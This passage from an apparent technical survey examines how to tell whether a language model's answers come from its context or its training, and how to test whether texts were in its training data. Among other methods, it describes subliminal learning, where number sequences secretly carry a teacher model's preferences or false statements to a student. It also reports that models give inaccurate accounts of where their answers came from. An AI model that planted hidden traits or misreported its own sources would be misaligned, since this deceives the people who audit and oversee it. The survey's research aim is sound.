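Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about such cases. They argue that a single axis from "context" to "weights" cannot represent an answer that draws on both, so they looked for two directions in a model's internal numbers, one for each source. The models' computations aligned more with the weights direction when the sources agreed, while the context direction became stronger towards the final answer when they conflicted.

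Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but Islam and colleagues had the models write explanations. They found their directions using prompts that told the models to follow only one source, so the directions may partly reflect how a model follows such instructions. They also report each source's share of the total, so a large share for the weights could mean that both sources contributed a lot or that neither did. They did find that changing the internal numbers along the direction for the weights reduced false statements, which is better evidence of a causal role than a probe's accuracy. But while the two methods disagree about answers that either source could supply, an internal signal can't settle where such an answer came from. A probe also works for only one model, and may need retraining whenever the developer updates that model.

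### Asking the model

The user could ask the model, "Did you get that from the biography or from your training?" This needs no special access, but the reply is also generated text, so it raises the same question about its source. If the model quotes a sentence from the biography, the user can check that the sentence is there. The quotation can show that the passage supports the answer, but the model may still have drawn the answer from its training.

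Claims about training sources are harder to check. Training keeps no record of which document each fact came from, so a model may name Wikipedia as its source only because Wikipedia is a likely place to find a composer's birthplace. If the training text named a source, the model may be able to repeat that name, but the name is also recalled from training and could be just as wrong.

The available evidence is mostly indirect and isn't encouraging. Cheng and colleagues examined 200 responses in which Llama 3.1 70B failed on a question when given a relevant passage, after answering it correctly without one. In 93.5 percent of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and even claimed to know too little to answer. The sample included only failures, so the figure is not a general error rate for self-reports. Brink and colleagues cite evidence that models often invent citations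 even when a search has returned the right documents. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that produced the answer.

A researcher could again use invented composers to test this directly. Controlling both the training data and the context, the researcher would ask the model for the source of each answer and compare its replies with the record. Good results would justify some trust in the model's reports about answers with only one possible source. If an answer was in both the training data and the context, the researcher still wouldn't know which source the model had used. Until such a test is done, a log of the prompt and the retrieved documents is a much better guide to what was in the input than the model's own account.

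### Answers that need both sources

Suppose the context says only that Ilse Varn was born in Tromsø, and a user asks for a famous modern church in Varn's home city. The model answers "the Arctic Cathedral". It got the city from the context and the church from its weights. It would probably have failed if either had been missing, so it makes no sense to ask which one the answer came from, or to assign each a percentage of the credit.

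The gain from context is misleading here. The passage never mentions a church, but adding it might still raise the probability of "the Arctic Cathedral" by five bits, as if it contained the answer. ContextCite would likewise give a high score to the sentence about Tromsø. Both results are correct about the effect of the passage, but they leave out the part of the answer that the model learned in training, which no change to the passage can remove.

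Testing each step separately is more useful. The investigator can give the model the passage and ask where Varn was born, then remove the passage and ask for a famous church in Tromsø. The investigator can also change the city in the passage to Bergen. If the model then names a church in Bergen, it must be combining the edited passage with knowledge from its weights, since the passage doesn't mention the new church either.

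Models are not always good at combining a fact from the context with one they learned in training. Cheng and colleagues tested questions that needed one fact from the context and one the model had already shown it knew. On a set of biology questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 24 percent of the time with no passage, when it could only guess or infer the answer. With a passage that supplied the missing fact, the rate rose to 63 percent. With both facts in the context, it was below 1 percent. A wrong answer to the question about the church is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know about the Arctic Cathedral.

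Longer answers often mix sources as well. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) studied nine models given context that agreed with what they had learned, and found that up to 30 percent of their responses' content came from trained knowledge. An investigator should therefore examine these answers claim by claim. ContextCite can do this by measuring the probability of a selected statement, given the context and the part of the response before it.

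But the response so far is also part of the context. If the model's first sentence says that Varn was born in Tromsø and its third says that Varn grew up in the Arctic, removing the biography may hardly affect the third sentence, because the first still names the city. The biography would then get a low score for a claim that depends on it. To trace the claim to the biography, the investigator also has to remove the earlier sentence, or have the model regenerate the whole response without the biography.

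## Cases between training and context

When a user tells a chatbot that Ilse Varn was born in Tromsø, the chatbot's model has context exposure to that claim. If the company later trains a new model on the conversation, the new model has training exposure to it. Other techniques are harder to classify. Some store a document in a form that is neither text nor part of the model's main weights, and some change the weights by training on data that never mentions what the model learns.

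### Prompts that become training data

Researchers who test a hosted model have to send it their questions. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) estimated how much test material OpenAI received this way in roughly the first year of ChatGPT. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers, researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Together they had entered about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, sometimes with the correct answers. When a paper didn't specify how much of a dataset the researchers had used, Balloccu and colleagues assumed they had used all of it. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Such items would also be hard to find in training data, because researchers surround them with instructions and sometimes reword them.

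Text from a conversation with a model can still become training data. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can opt out, but only for new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API (the interface for software developers) unless the customer agrees, though it invites API customers to share their evaluation data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets consumers choose whether their conversations are used for training and excludes deleted conversations from future training.

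In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that every API call contains the full test question, so whether a private test stays private depends on what the provider does with its logs. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a technical remedy in which Google ran a Gemini Flash Lite model in a sealed computing environment that hid the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

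If a provider trains on the questions it receives, a test can give a clean score for one version of a model and a contaminated score for the next. Anyone who claims that a model has or hasn't seen the test therefore has to specify the version.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to act without a document as it did with the document. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher has the document in its context and its weights stay fixed. The student gets only the question, and training adjusts its weights to make its probabilities match the teacher's:

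$$\min_{\hat M}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[P_M(y\mid d,q)\,\big\|\,P_{\hat M}(y\mid q)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the teacher, $\hat M$ the student, $d$ the document, $q$ the question and $y$ a possible answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the teacher, with Varn's biography in its context, gives "Tromsø" a probability of 0.90, and the student starts at 0.02. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is about 3.2 (with natural logarithms). When the student reaches 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01.

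Earlier work used context distillation to build a fixed set of principles or a persona into a model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses it to teach new facts without having to write questions. The teacher predicts a sentence from a document with all the preceding sentences in its context, and the student learns to make the same predictions without them.

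They trained several models on 5,000 invented news-style passages about changes in the world. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Version of the model | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, set to learn the most facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, set to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
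| Context distillation, set to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which Padmanabhan and colleagues selected by the same rule. Distillation taught the model more new facts than gentler fine-tuning did, and both preserved its other skills about equally well.

Context distillation is clearly training exposure, since it changes the student's weights. But in its general form the student never processes the document the teacher reads, which affects those weights only through the teacher's probabilities. An investigator therefore has to search what the teacher read as well as the student's inputs, which could include the question "Where was Ilse Varn born?" but not her biography.

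### Trained caches and document adapters

A transformer computes a key and a value for each token in each layer. Attention uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and copies information from their values. Software caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

*Cartridges* (2025) replaces the cache for a long document with a smaller one made by training. The model first generates practice conversations about parts of the document. Training then adjusts the numbers in the cache until the model's predictions with the cache match its predictions with the text. *Cartridges++* (2026) writes the objective as

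$$C_x^*=\arg\min_{C_x}\sum_{(s,\tilde x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,s_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid C_x,s_{<t})\big]$$

where $\tilde x$ is a part of document $x$, $s$ a practice conversation and $C_x$ the cache. This is the same kind of loss as in context distillation, but the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and only the cache changes. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives compression of 10 to 100 times. The finished cache takes the place of the document at the start of the context, though it contains no text that a person could read.

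An adapter stores the information as a small addition to the weights. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ scales the change. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

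Developers normally train an adapter on many examples. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document once and output an adapter for it. The model can then answer questions about the document without the document in its context.

*Internalizer* (2026) does this for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's most probable next token was correct 84.9 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent without the adapter. The paper describes the context window as empty, but the test supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the model could predict many tokens even without the adapter. The 84.9 percent result therefore does not mean that the model could recite most of the document without being given the preceding tokens.

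Training produces a cache of this kind, but the model uses it as context. A document adapter changes the weights, but a service can load it for one request and remove it for the next. A closed-book test with Varn's adapter loaded would seem to show that the model's original weights contained Varn's birthplace, so the tester has to record which files were loaded.

### Learning during a task

In test-time training, a system changes its weights while it works. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) receives comments from a supervisor. A hypernetwork turns these comments into an adapter, and the agent repeats the process as more comments arrive. If the supervisor writes "Varn was born in Tromsø, not Oslo", the correction can affect later steps without staying in the context.

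An agent that updates its weights from feedback during use violates the usual assumption that answering questions leaves the weights unchanged. If it takes a fifty-question test, feedback on the first forty questions could influence its answer to the forty-first. Evaluators would need to restore the original weights before each question, or state that they are also measuring learning during the test.

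Saved notes give a similar result with fixed weights. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested this with programming tasks spread over several sessions. In a typical task, an early session mentions a private marker that all future exports must contain. The agent passes the last session only if its program reproduces the marker exactly, though neither the prompt nor the available files contain it. The agent passed 21 of 180 attempts without memory, 82 with word-for-word notes and 97 with a commercial memory system. Having some memory clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that the commercial system is better than word-for-word notes.

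Saved notes reach the model through its context, so opting out of training does not keep the model from receiving them. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and for the use of conversations in training.

### Rewards from hidden tests

In reinforcement learning for programming, software often runs a model's code against hidden tests and rewards code that passes. Suppose one test requires a program to spell Varn's birthplace "Tromso", without the Norwegian letter, and the instructions don't mention this. The rewards will then favour "Tromso", although the model never reads the test. (Coding agents may also recall hidden tests from training text, which is a different route.)

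The amount a reward can reveal has a limit. If a program passes with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about the tests. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01. Even at 0.01, 100,000 attempts could carry about 8,000 bits, enough in principle to specify 1,000 characters of text. Training will retain far less than that, and much of what it retains may be ordinary programming skill. More detailed rewards, such as the number of tests passed, raise the limit.

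Developers can pass on information in the same way by choosing between models. Truong and colleagues describe competitions in which entrants get public feedback during development but a separate hidden test set decides the final ranking. If a developer submits 1,024 versions of a model to a private test and keeps the best, the choice can carry up to 10 bits of information about the test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this if the developer keeps receiving scores, so a record of training exposure should list the graders as well as the text.

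### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, someone who knew where to look could find the relevant document, comment or test. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data has no visible connection with what the model learns. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
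2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else.
3. A student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, trains on the numbers without the prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

The prompt apparently slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and training the student to reproduce those choices can also move it towards the teacher's preference, though researchers disagree about the details. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model, but there is some evidence of weak transfer between different base models.

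The effect also depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), which used 25,800 number sequences, a student that could change all its weights named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter named it 87 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect was weak at both very low and very high ranks, and concluded that it was an artifact of adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the size of the learning steps separately for each rank, the effect declined steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to produce the effect.

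In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) obtained the effect with full fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences. Instead of prompting the teacher, they added a trained direction to its activations. They could also pass on whole phrases. Training on the teacher's number sequences made false statements such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple" more probable, though the students still rarely produced them. The researchers could largely recover the teacher's direction by training a single vector on the same data, so the signal wasn't completely hidden.

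The counterfactual definition counts the number lists as exposure to a love of cats, because a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher does not acquire that preference. No rule that compares texts would count the lists as exposure to it.

### Three practical criteria

For managing information in a deployed system, three questions are more useful than the label "training" or "context". Does the information remain available after the user clears the input and starts a new conversation? Does it reach other users? Can the operator delete it without changing the model's main weights?

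| Case | Survives clearing the input? | Reaches other users? | Deletable without changing the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reused for training | Only in a later model that trains on them | Yes, through that model | Only before training, by deleting the stored prompts |
| Context distillation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained caches and document adapters | Yes, as files that the service can load again | Only if the service loads them for others | Yes |
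| Test-time training | Yes, until the system restores the old weights | Only if they share the changed copy | Yes if the change is in a separate adapter |
| Saved notes | Yes, if the software adds them to the new input | Usually not | Yes |
| Rewards from hidden tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subliminal learning | Yes | Yes | No |

The three rows that end in "No" assume that the change is in the model's main weights. If the change is still in an adapter, as in many subliminal learning experiments, deleting the adapter removes it. Saved notes and trained caches have nearly the same answers in the table, though saved notes are readable text and a trained cache is a block of numbers produced by training.

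### A matter of degree?

These cases are a good argument that training and context are the ends of a continuous range. The same distillation loss can put a document into all the weights, a small adapter or a cache, and the only difference is which numbers the software may adjust. Persistence doesn't separate training from context either, because a system prompt can affect millions of users for a year, while an adapter made during a task may last for minutes.

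The effect of what a model learns in training can also depend on the context. Nief and colleagues gave a student model a preference for wolves by training it on numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The preference was in the adapter, but it hardly showed without that prompt. With the prompt, 97.9 percent of the model's answers about animals contained "wolf", compared with 13.0 percent with no system prompt and 0.9 percent with one that called it Qwen. Before training, the figure was 8.9 percent.

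This argument refutes the idea that every method of supplying information must be one kind or the other, but an investigator still has to find out where the information is now. Main weights, adapters, caches, notes and prompts are separate stores, and an operator can usually remove or replace one without changing the others. Suppose a service says in a new conversation that Varn was born in Tromsø. An investigator with access can turn off memory, clear the system prompt, and unload any caches and adapters, repeating the question after each change. If the answer disappears when the adapter is unloaded, retraining the main weights would be wasted effort. Deleting saved notes won't remove the answer if it remains after all these changes.

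The procedure can fail when two stores hold the same fact, so the investigator should also test each store with the others removed. In the wolf experiment, after clearing the system prompt, the investigator should also try the prompts used in training, because the weights may contain something that an empty input doesn't reveal.

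## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so someone who wants to know whether a commercial model trained on a biography of Ilse Varn usually has only the model to examine. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The investigator must first choose a rule for when two texts count as the same. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, but that probability can be high for many other reasons.

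### Scores from a single model

The simplest test is to classify a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. However, loss mostly measures how hard the text is to predict. Any model has a low loss on a list of weekdays, while a page of rare names can have a high loss even after the model has trained on it.

Some scores try to correct for difficulty. The zlib ratio divides the loss by the text's size after compression, so a low loss counts for less if the text is repetitive. Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), uses only the least probable tokens:

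$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_t\in E}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $E$ contains the K percent of tokens that the model gives the lowest probabilities. If K is 20 and Varn's biography has 200 tokens, the score averages over the 40 least probable tokens, which are probably names, dates and places. If the model gives even these tokens fairly high probabilities, it may have trained on the biography.

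Researchers usually summarize such a test by its AUC. If $s_+$ is the score of a random member and $s_-$ that of a random non-member,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_+=s_-)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities that these scores need. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only text. It gives a model the opening of a document, samples several continuations and measures how much of the real continuation they reproduce. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia excerpts, the test reached an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method.

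### Comparison with reference models

A better way to allow for difficulty is to find out how probable the text is for models that did not train on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built a test called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) on this idea:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that some train on the text and others do not.
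2. Measure each reference model's loss on the text. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. Measure the target model's loss $\ell$ on the text and compare how well it fits the two curves:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{trained on }x)}{p(\ell\mid\text{not trained on }x)}$$

Suppose the loss on Varn's biography averages 2.0 in reference models that trained on it and 2.3 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the ratio is about 20, so this loss is about 20 times as probable if the model trained on the biography as if it did not. The counterfactual definition of membership also compares these two groups.

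Carlini and colleagues also argued that average accuracy is a poor way to judge a test. When they applied the simple loss test to an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members, it was correct 60 percent of the time. But of the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which the test ranked as most likely to be members, only 48 percent were members. The test was good at recognizing non-members but could not reliably identify members. They therefore recommended reporting the share of members a test identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as 0.1 percent.

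LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires training the reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to measure how well it could work. They used 128 reference models for each main test. For models trained once on the Chinchilla amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size.

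Repetition made members easier to identify. For a model with 44 million weights, the test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data. When the researchers used half as much data and trained on it twice, the AUC was 0.744. The test conditions were nearly ideal, because the researchers knew the training recipe and had the same pool of data. Outsiders testing a similar model with methods that need less compute would probably do worse.

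Many individual decisions could also change with the random seed used in training. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members in one model, 287 were not members. None of the 713 real members was realistically extractable, since even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A model can therefore show signs of having trained on Varn's biography without being able to recite it.

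### Differences in date and style

Yet several earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with tests that needed much less computation. Their scores were high mainly because of how they chose non-members. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 2023. A model trained in 2022 will assign a lower probability to an article about events in 2023 than to one from 2016, even if neither was in its training data, because the 2023 events happened after it was trained.

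*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that classifiers with no access to the model could outperform the best published membership tests on several of the datasets used to evaluate such tests. The classifiers relied only on differences between the member and non-member texts. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same distribution, most membership tests performed close to chance.

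Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in WikiMIA and built a harder dataset from old and new versions of the same articles. Using the same articles removes most differences in topic, but the two versions still come from different years.

### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which documents to insert when they reran part of OLMo 2's training. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally difficult for the model beforehand. The researchers flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to insert into the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B. They used the released model, which had not seen the inserted documents, for comparison.

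For each document $d$, they computed the gain in average log-likelihood per token:

$$\tau(d)=L_{\text{rerun}}(d)-L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

They then subtracted the left-out document's gain from its inserted partner's gain. On average, this removes changes that affected both documents, such as a general improvement on scientific papers.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. A search of the original training data had found no passage of 40 or more words in common with these documents. One exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, making a typical token about 2.2 percent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs, so a single exposure almost certainly has a measurable effect.

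The trace was still too weak to identify most documents. The difference in gain between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect. With the twin as a reference, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate the test identified only 3.8 percent of members. Without a reference, the AUC was 0.519 for loss and 0.527 for Min-K%. The best reference-free score had an AUC of 0.566, and none identified more than 1.6 percent of members.

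A refinement that allowed for random variation between tokens raised the share identified with the twin to 8.8 percent. Also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4 percent. Without the refinement, separate thresholds identified 52 percent of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers. Short, formulaic posts are thus much easier to identify than full papers, if the investigator has similar posts known to be non-members.

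ArXiv papers that were never inserted also gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the membership effect of 0.0232 for arXiv papers, probably because the rerun trained on many other arXiv papers, which made up 90 percent of the inserted tokens. An investigator without comparable non-members could easily mistake this gain for evidence of membership. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flagged non-members that closely resembled members, and warned that a developer accused of misusing data could exploit this in court.

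### Repetition, decay and post-training

The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The table shows the results for arXiv papers.

| Copies in the training data | Average effect (nats per token) | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough because each of those rows has only about 100 pairs and one or two non-members set the threshold. Even so, a biography of Varn that several websites reprinted should be much easier to identify as training data than one that appeared once.

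Banaei and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during training and found that the timing of a document's insertion mattered, although it made little difference in the final model. Documents inserted early had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21 percent remained at the end. For documents inserted late, the peak was 0.0217 and 82 percent remained. Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018. Early documents had a larger peak effect because the learning steps shrank during this stage, but that effect also had longer to fade. With a different schedule of step sizes, these two differences might not cancel out.

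The researchers also put both models through OLMo 2's official post-training. Afterwards, 89 percent of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697. Releasing only the chat version of a model therefore doesn't remove the evidence, at least for a model of this size.

### What a positive result means

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model trained on Varn's biography, and the test comes back positive. With a true-positive rate of 3.8 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the probability of membership becomes

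$$\frac{0.10\times0.038}{0.10\times0.038+0.90\times0.01}\approx0.30$$

Out of 1,000 such biographies, 100 would be members and about 4 of these would test positive. Another 9 positives would come from the 900 non-members. So a biography that tests positive is still probably a non-member, even though the test wrongly flags only one non-member in a hundred.

The starting probability that the text was in the training data matters a great deal. A positive result raises a 50 percent chance to 79 percent, but a 0.2 percent chance to only about 0.8 percent. A negative result barely changes the probability, lowering a 10 percent chance to 9.7 percent, because the test misses more than 96 percent of the texts that were in the training data.

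### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with many composers' biographies is in a much better position than someone with only one. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference between partners was 0.71 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2\approx12.3$$

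pairs, or 13 after rounding up. The two numbers in the numerator come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The table shows how the result depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The published checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original midtraining data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
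| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Nobody outside the experiment would have the exact twin, but the second row shows that a model trained on the data in a different order is nearly as good. Obtaining almost the same data is harder, and is rarely possible for a commercial model.

The non-members also have to resemble the texts being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data, the test wrongly declared the papers members in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because the difference between the two kinds of text does not average out. The publisher therefore needs comparable biographies that the model certainly did not train on, such as unpublished ones that differ from the published ones only by chance.

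### Why ordinary tests fall short of proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a text. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the result would be improbable if the model had not trained on it. The relevant false-positive rate is

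$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr\big[T(f,x)\in S\mid f\text{ trained without }x\big]$$

where $T$ is the test's score for model $f$ and text $x$, and $S$ is the range of scores that count as positive. To measure this rate, the accuser would have to train the model again, many times, without the text. Outsiders lack both the data and the money to do so.

Most researchers instead run the test on other texts they know are non-members, but this doesn't measure the same thing. By chance, a model that wasn't trained on Varn's biography might predict it unusually well and still behave normally on every other non-member. The false-positive rate on the other texts would then be very low, even though the test would be wrong about the disputed text.

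Suitable non-members are also hard to find. Texts written after the training cutoff differ from members in date. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can only support claims about that short period. The developer may also have collected the source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of its texts from just before the cutoff are members.

Unpublished drafts resemble the published text and were never available to the developer, so they seem to be a better comparison, but they can still mislead because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text of the book. Similarly, if a concert programme paraphrased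 Varn's published biography, a model that trained on the programme might assign a higher probability to the published version than to an earlier draft.

The argument is convincing when applied to outsiders who accuse a developer of training on one particular text. It doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers control the training data, and Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is useful for testing privacy protections in those experiments.

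### Canaries and random order

The accuser can avoid retraining by making a random choice before publication. Suppose Varn's publisher picks a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of the web page that contains the biography. Such a planted string is called a canary. Later, the publisher ranks the real number and the alternatives by the model's loss on each, lowest first. If the model never trained on the number or on anything that depended on it, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the probability that it is among the first $k$ of $|R|$ possible numbers is at most $k/|R|$.

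*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure called exposure, which expresses the rank in bits:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so the real number has the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits if it ranks first. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, and the probability of ranking that high or higher by chance is one in a million. Each additional bit of exposure halves this probability. The publisher can estimate the rank from a large random sample of the alternatives.

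A canary has to be in place before the developer collects the page, so it cannot help with a biography the model may already have trained on. The developer's software may also remove hidden code, and a single copy may affect the model too little to detect, so a low exposure is poor evidence that the developer did not use the page. A high exposure is strong evidence that the model trained on the canary, although it could have done so from a copy on another website.

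To watermark a text, software uses a randomly chosen secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly favours the green ones when it writes or rewrites the text. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect that preference even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked.

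They also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, if the passage is long and could plausibly have continued in a huge number of other ways. If $P$ is the set of prompts the accuser tries and $U$ the set of plausible outputs, they estimate a false-positive rate of at most about $|P|/|U|$. This assumes that all outputs are equally likely, which is only roughly true, and nobody can count $U$ exactly. Cooper and colleagues made a more direct check by running the same extraction test on unseen books.

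For a benchmark, the order of the questions can play a similar role to a canary. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the log-likelihood of the questions in their published order with their log-likelihood in random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to prefer it. A basic version of the test tries $m$ random orders and counts the number $b$ that are at least as probable as the published one. The probability of such a good result by chance is at most

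$$\frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to all of 999 random orders, the chance of this happening without exposure to the file is one in a thousand. This figure does not hold if the published order follows topic or difficulty, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order without having seen the file. The test can also miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training. A positive result applies to the file as a whole and does not show which questions affected the model.

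### Limiting false accusations

Another reply to Zhang and colleagues is to make a claim about a list of texts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, select texts from a set of candidates and limit the expected share of non-members on the resulting list. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all non-members that a test flags. Their method works with any membership score:

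1. Compute the score for every candidate and for $n$ known non-members.
2. Give each candidate a p-value of $(1+c)/(n+1)$, where $c$ is the number of known non-members that look at least as much like members.
3. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. List the first $k$ candidates. Here $\alpha$ is the share of errors the investigator will accept.

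With 100 candidates and a limit of 10 percent, the list can contain ten texts if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.01. Liu and colleagues also estimate how many of the candidates are members, which lets them use a less strict threshold.

On WikiMIA, with a 5 percent limit on the share of non-members in the list, 4.9 percent of the texts listed for one model were non-members. An earlier method with the same aim had an error rate of 13.1 percent. But strict limits produced short lists. With a limit of 10 percent, the method found between 0.5 and 5.9 percent of the members, depending on the model and the score. A limit of 30 percent raised this to between 10 and 53 percent, but few courts would accept a list on which nearly a third of the entries could be wrong.

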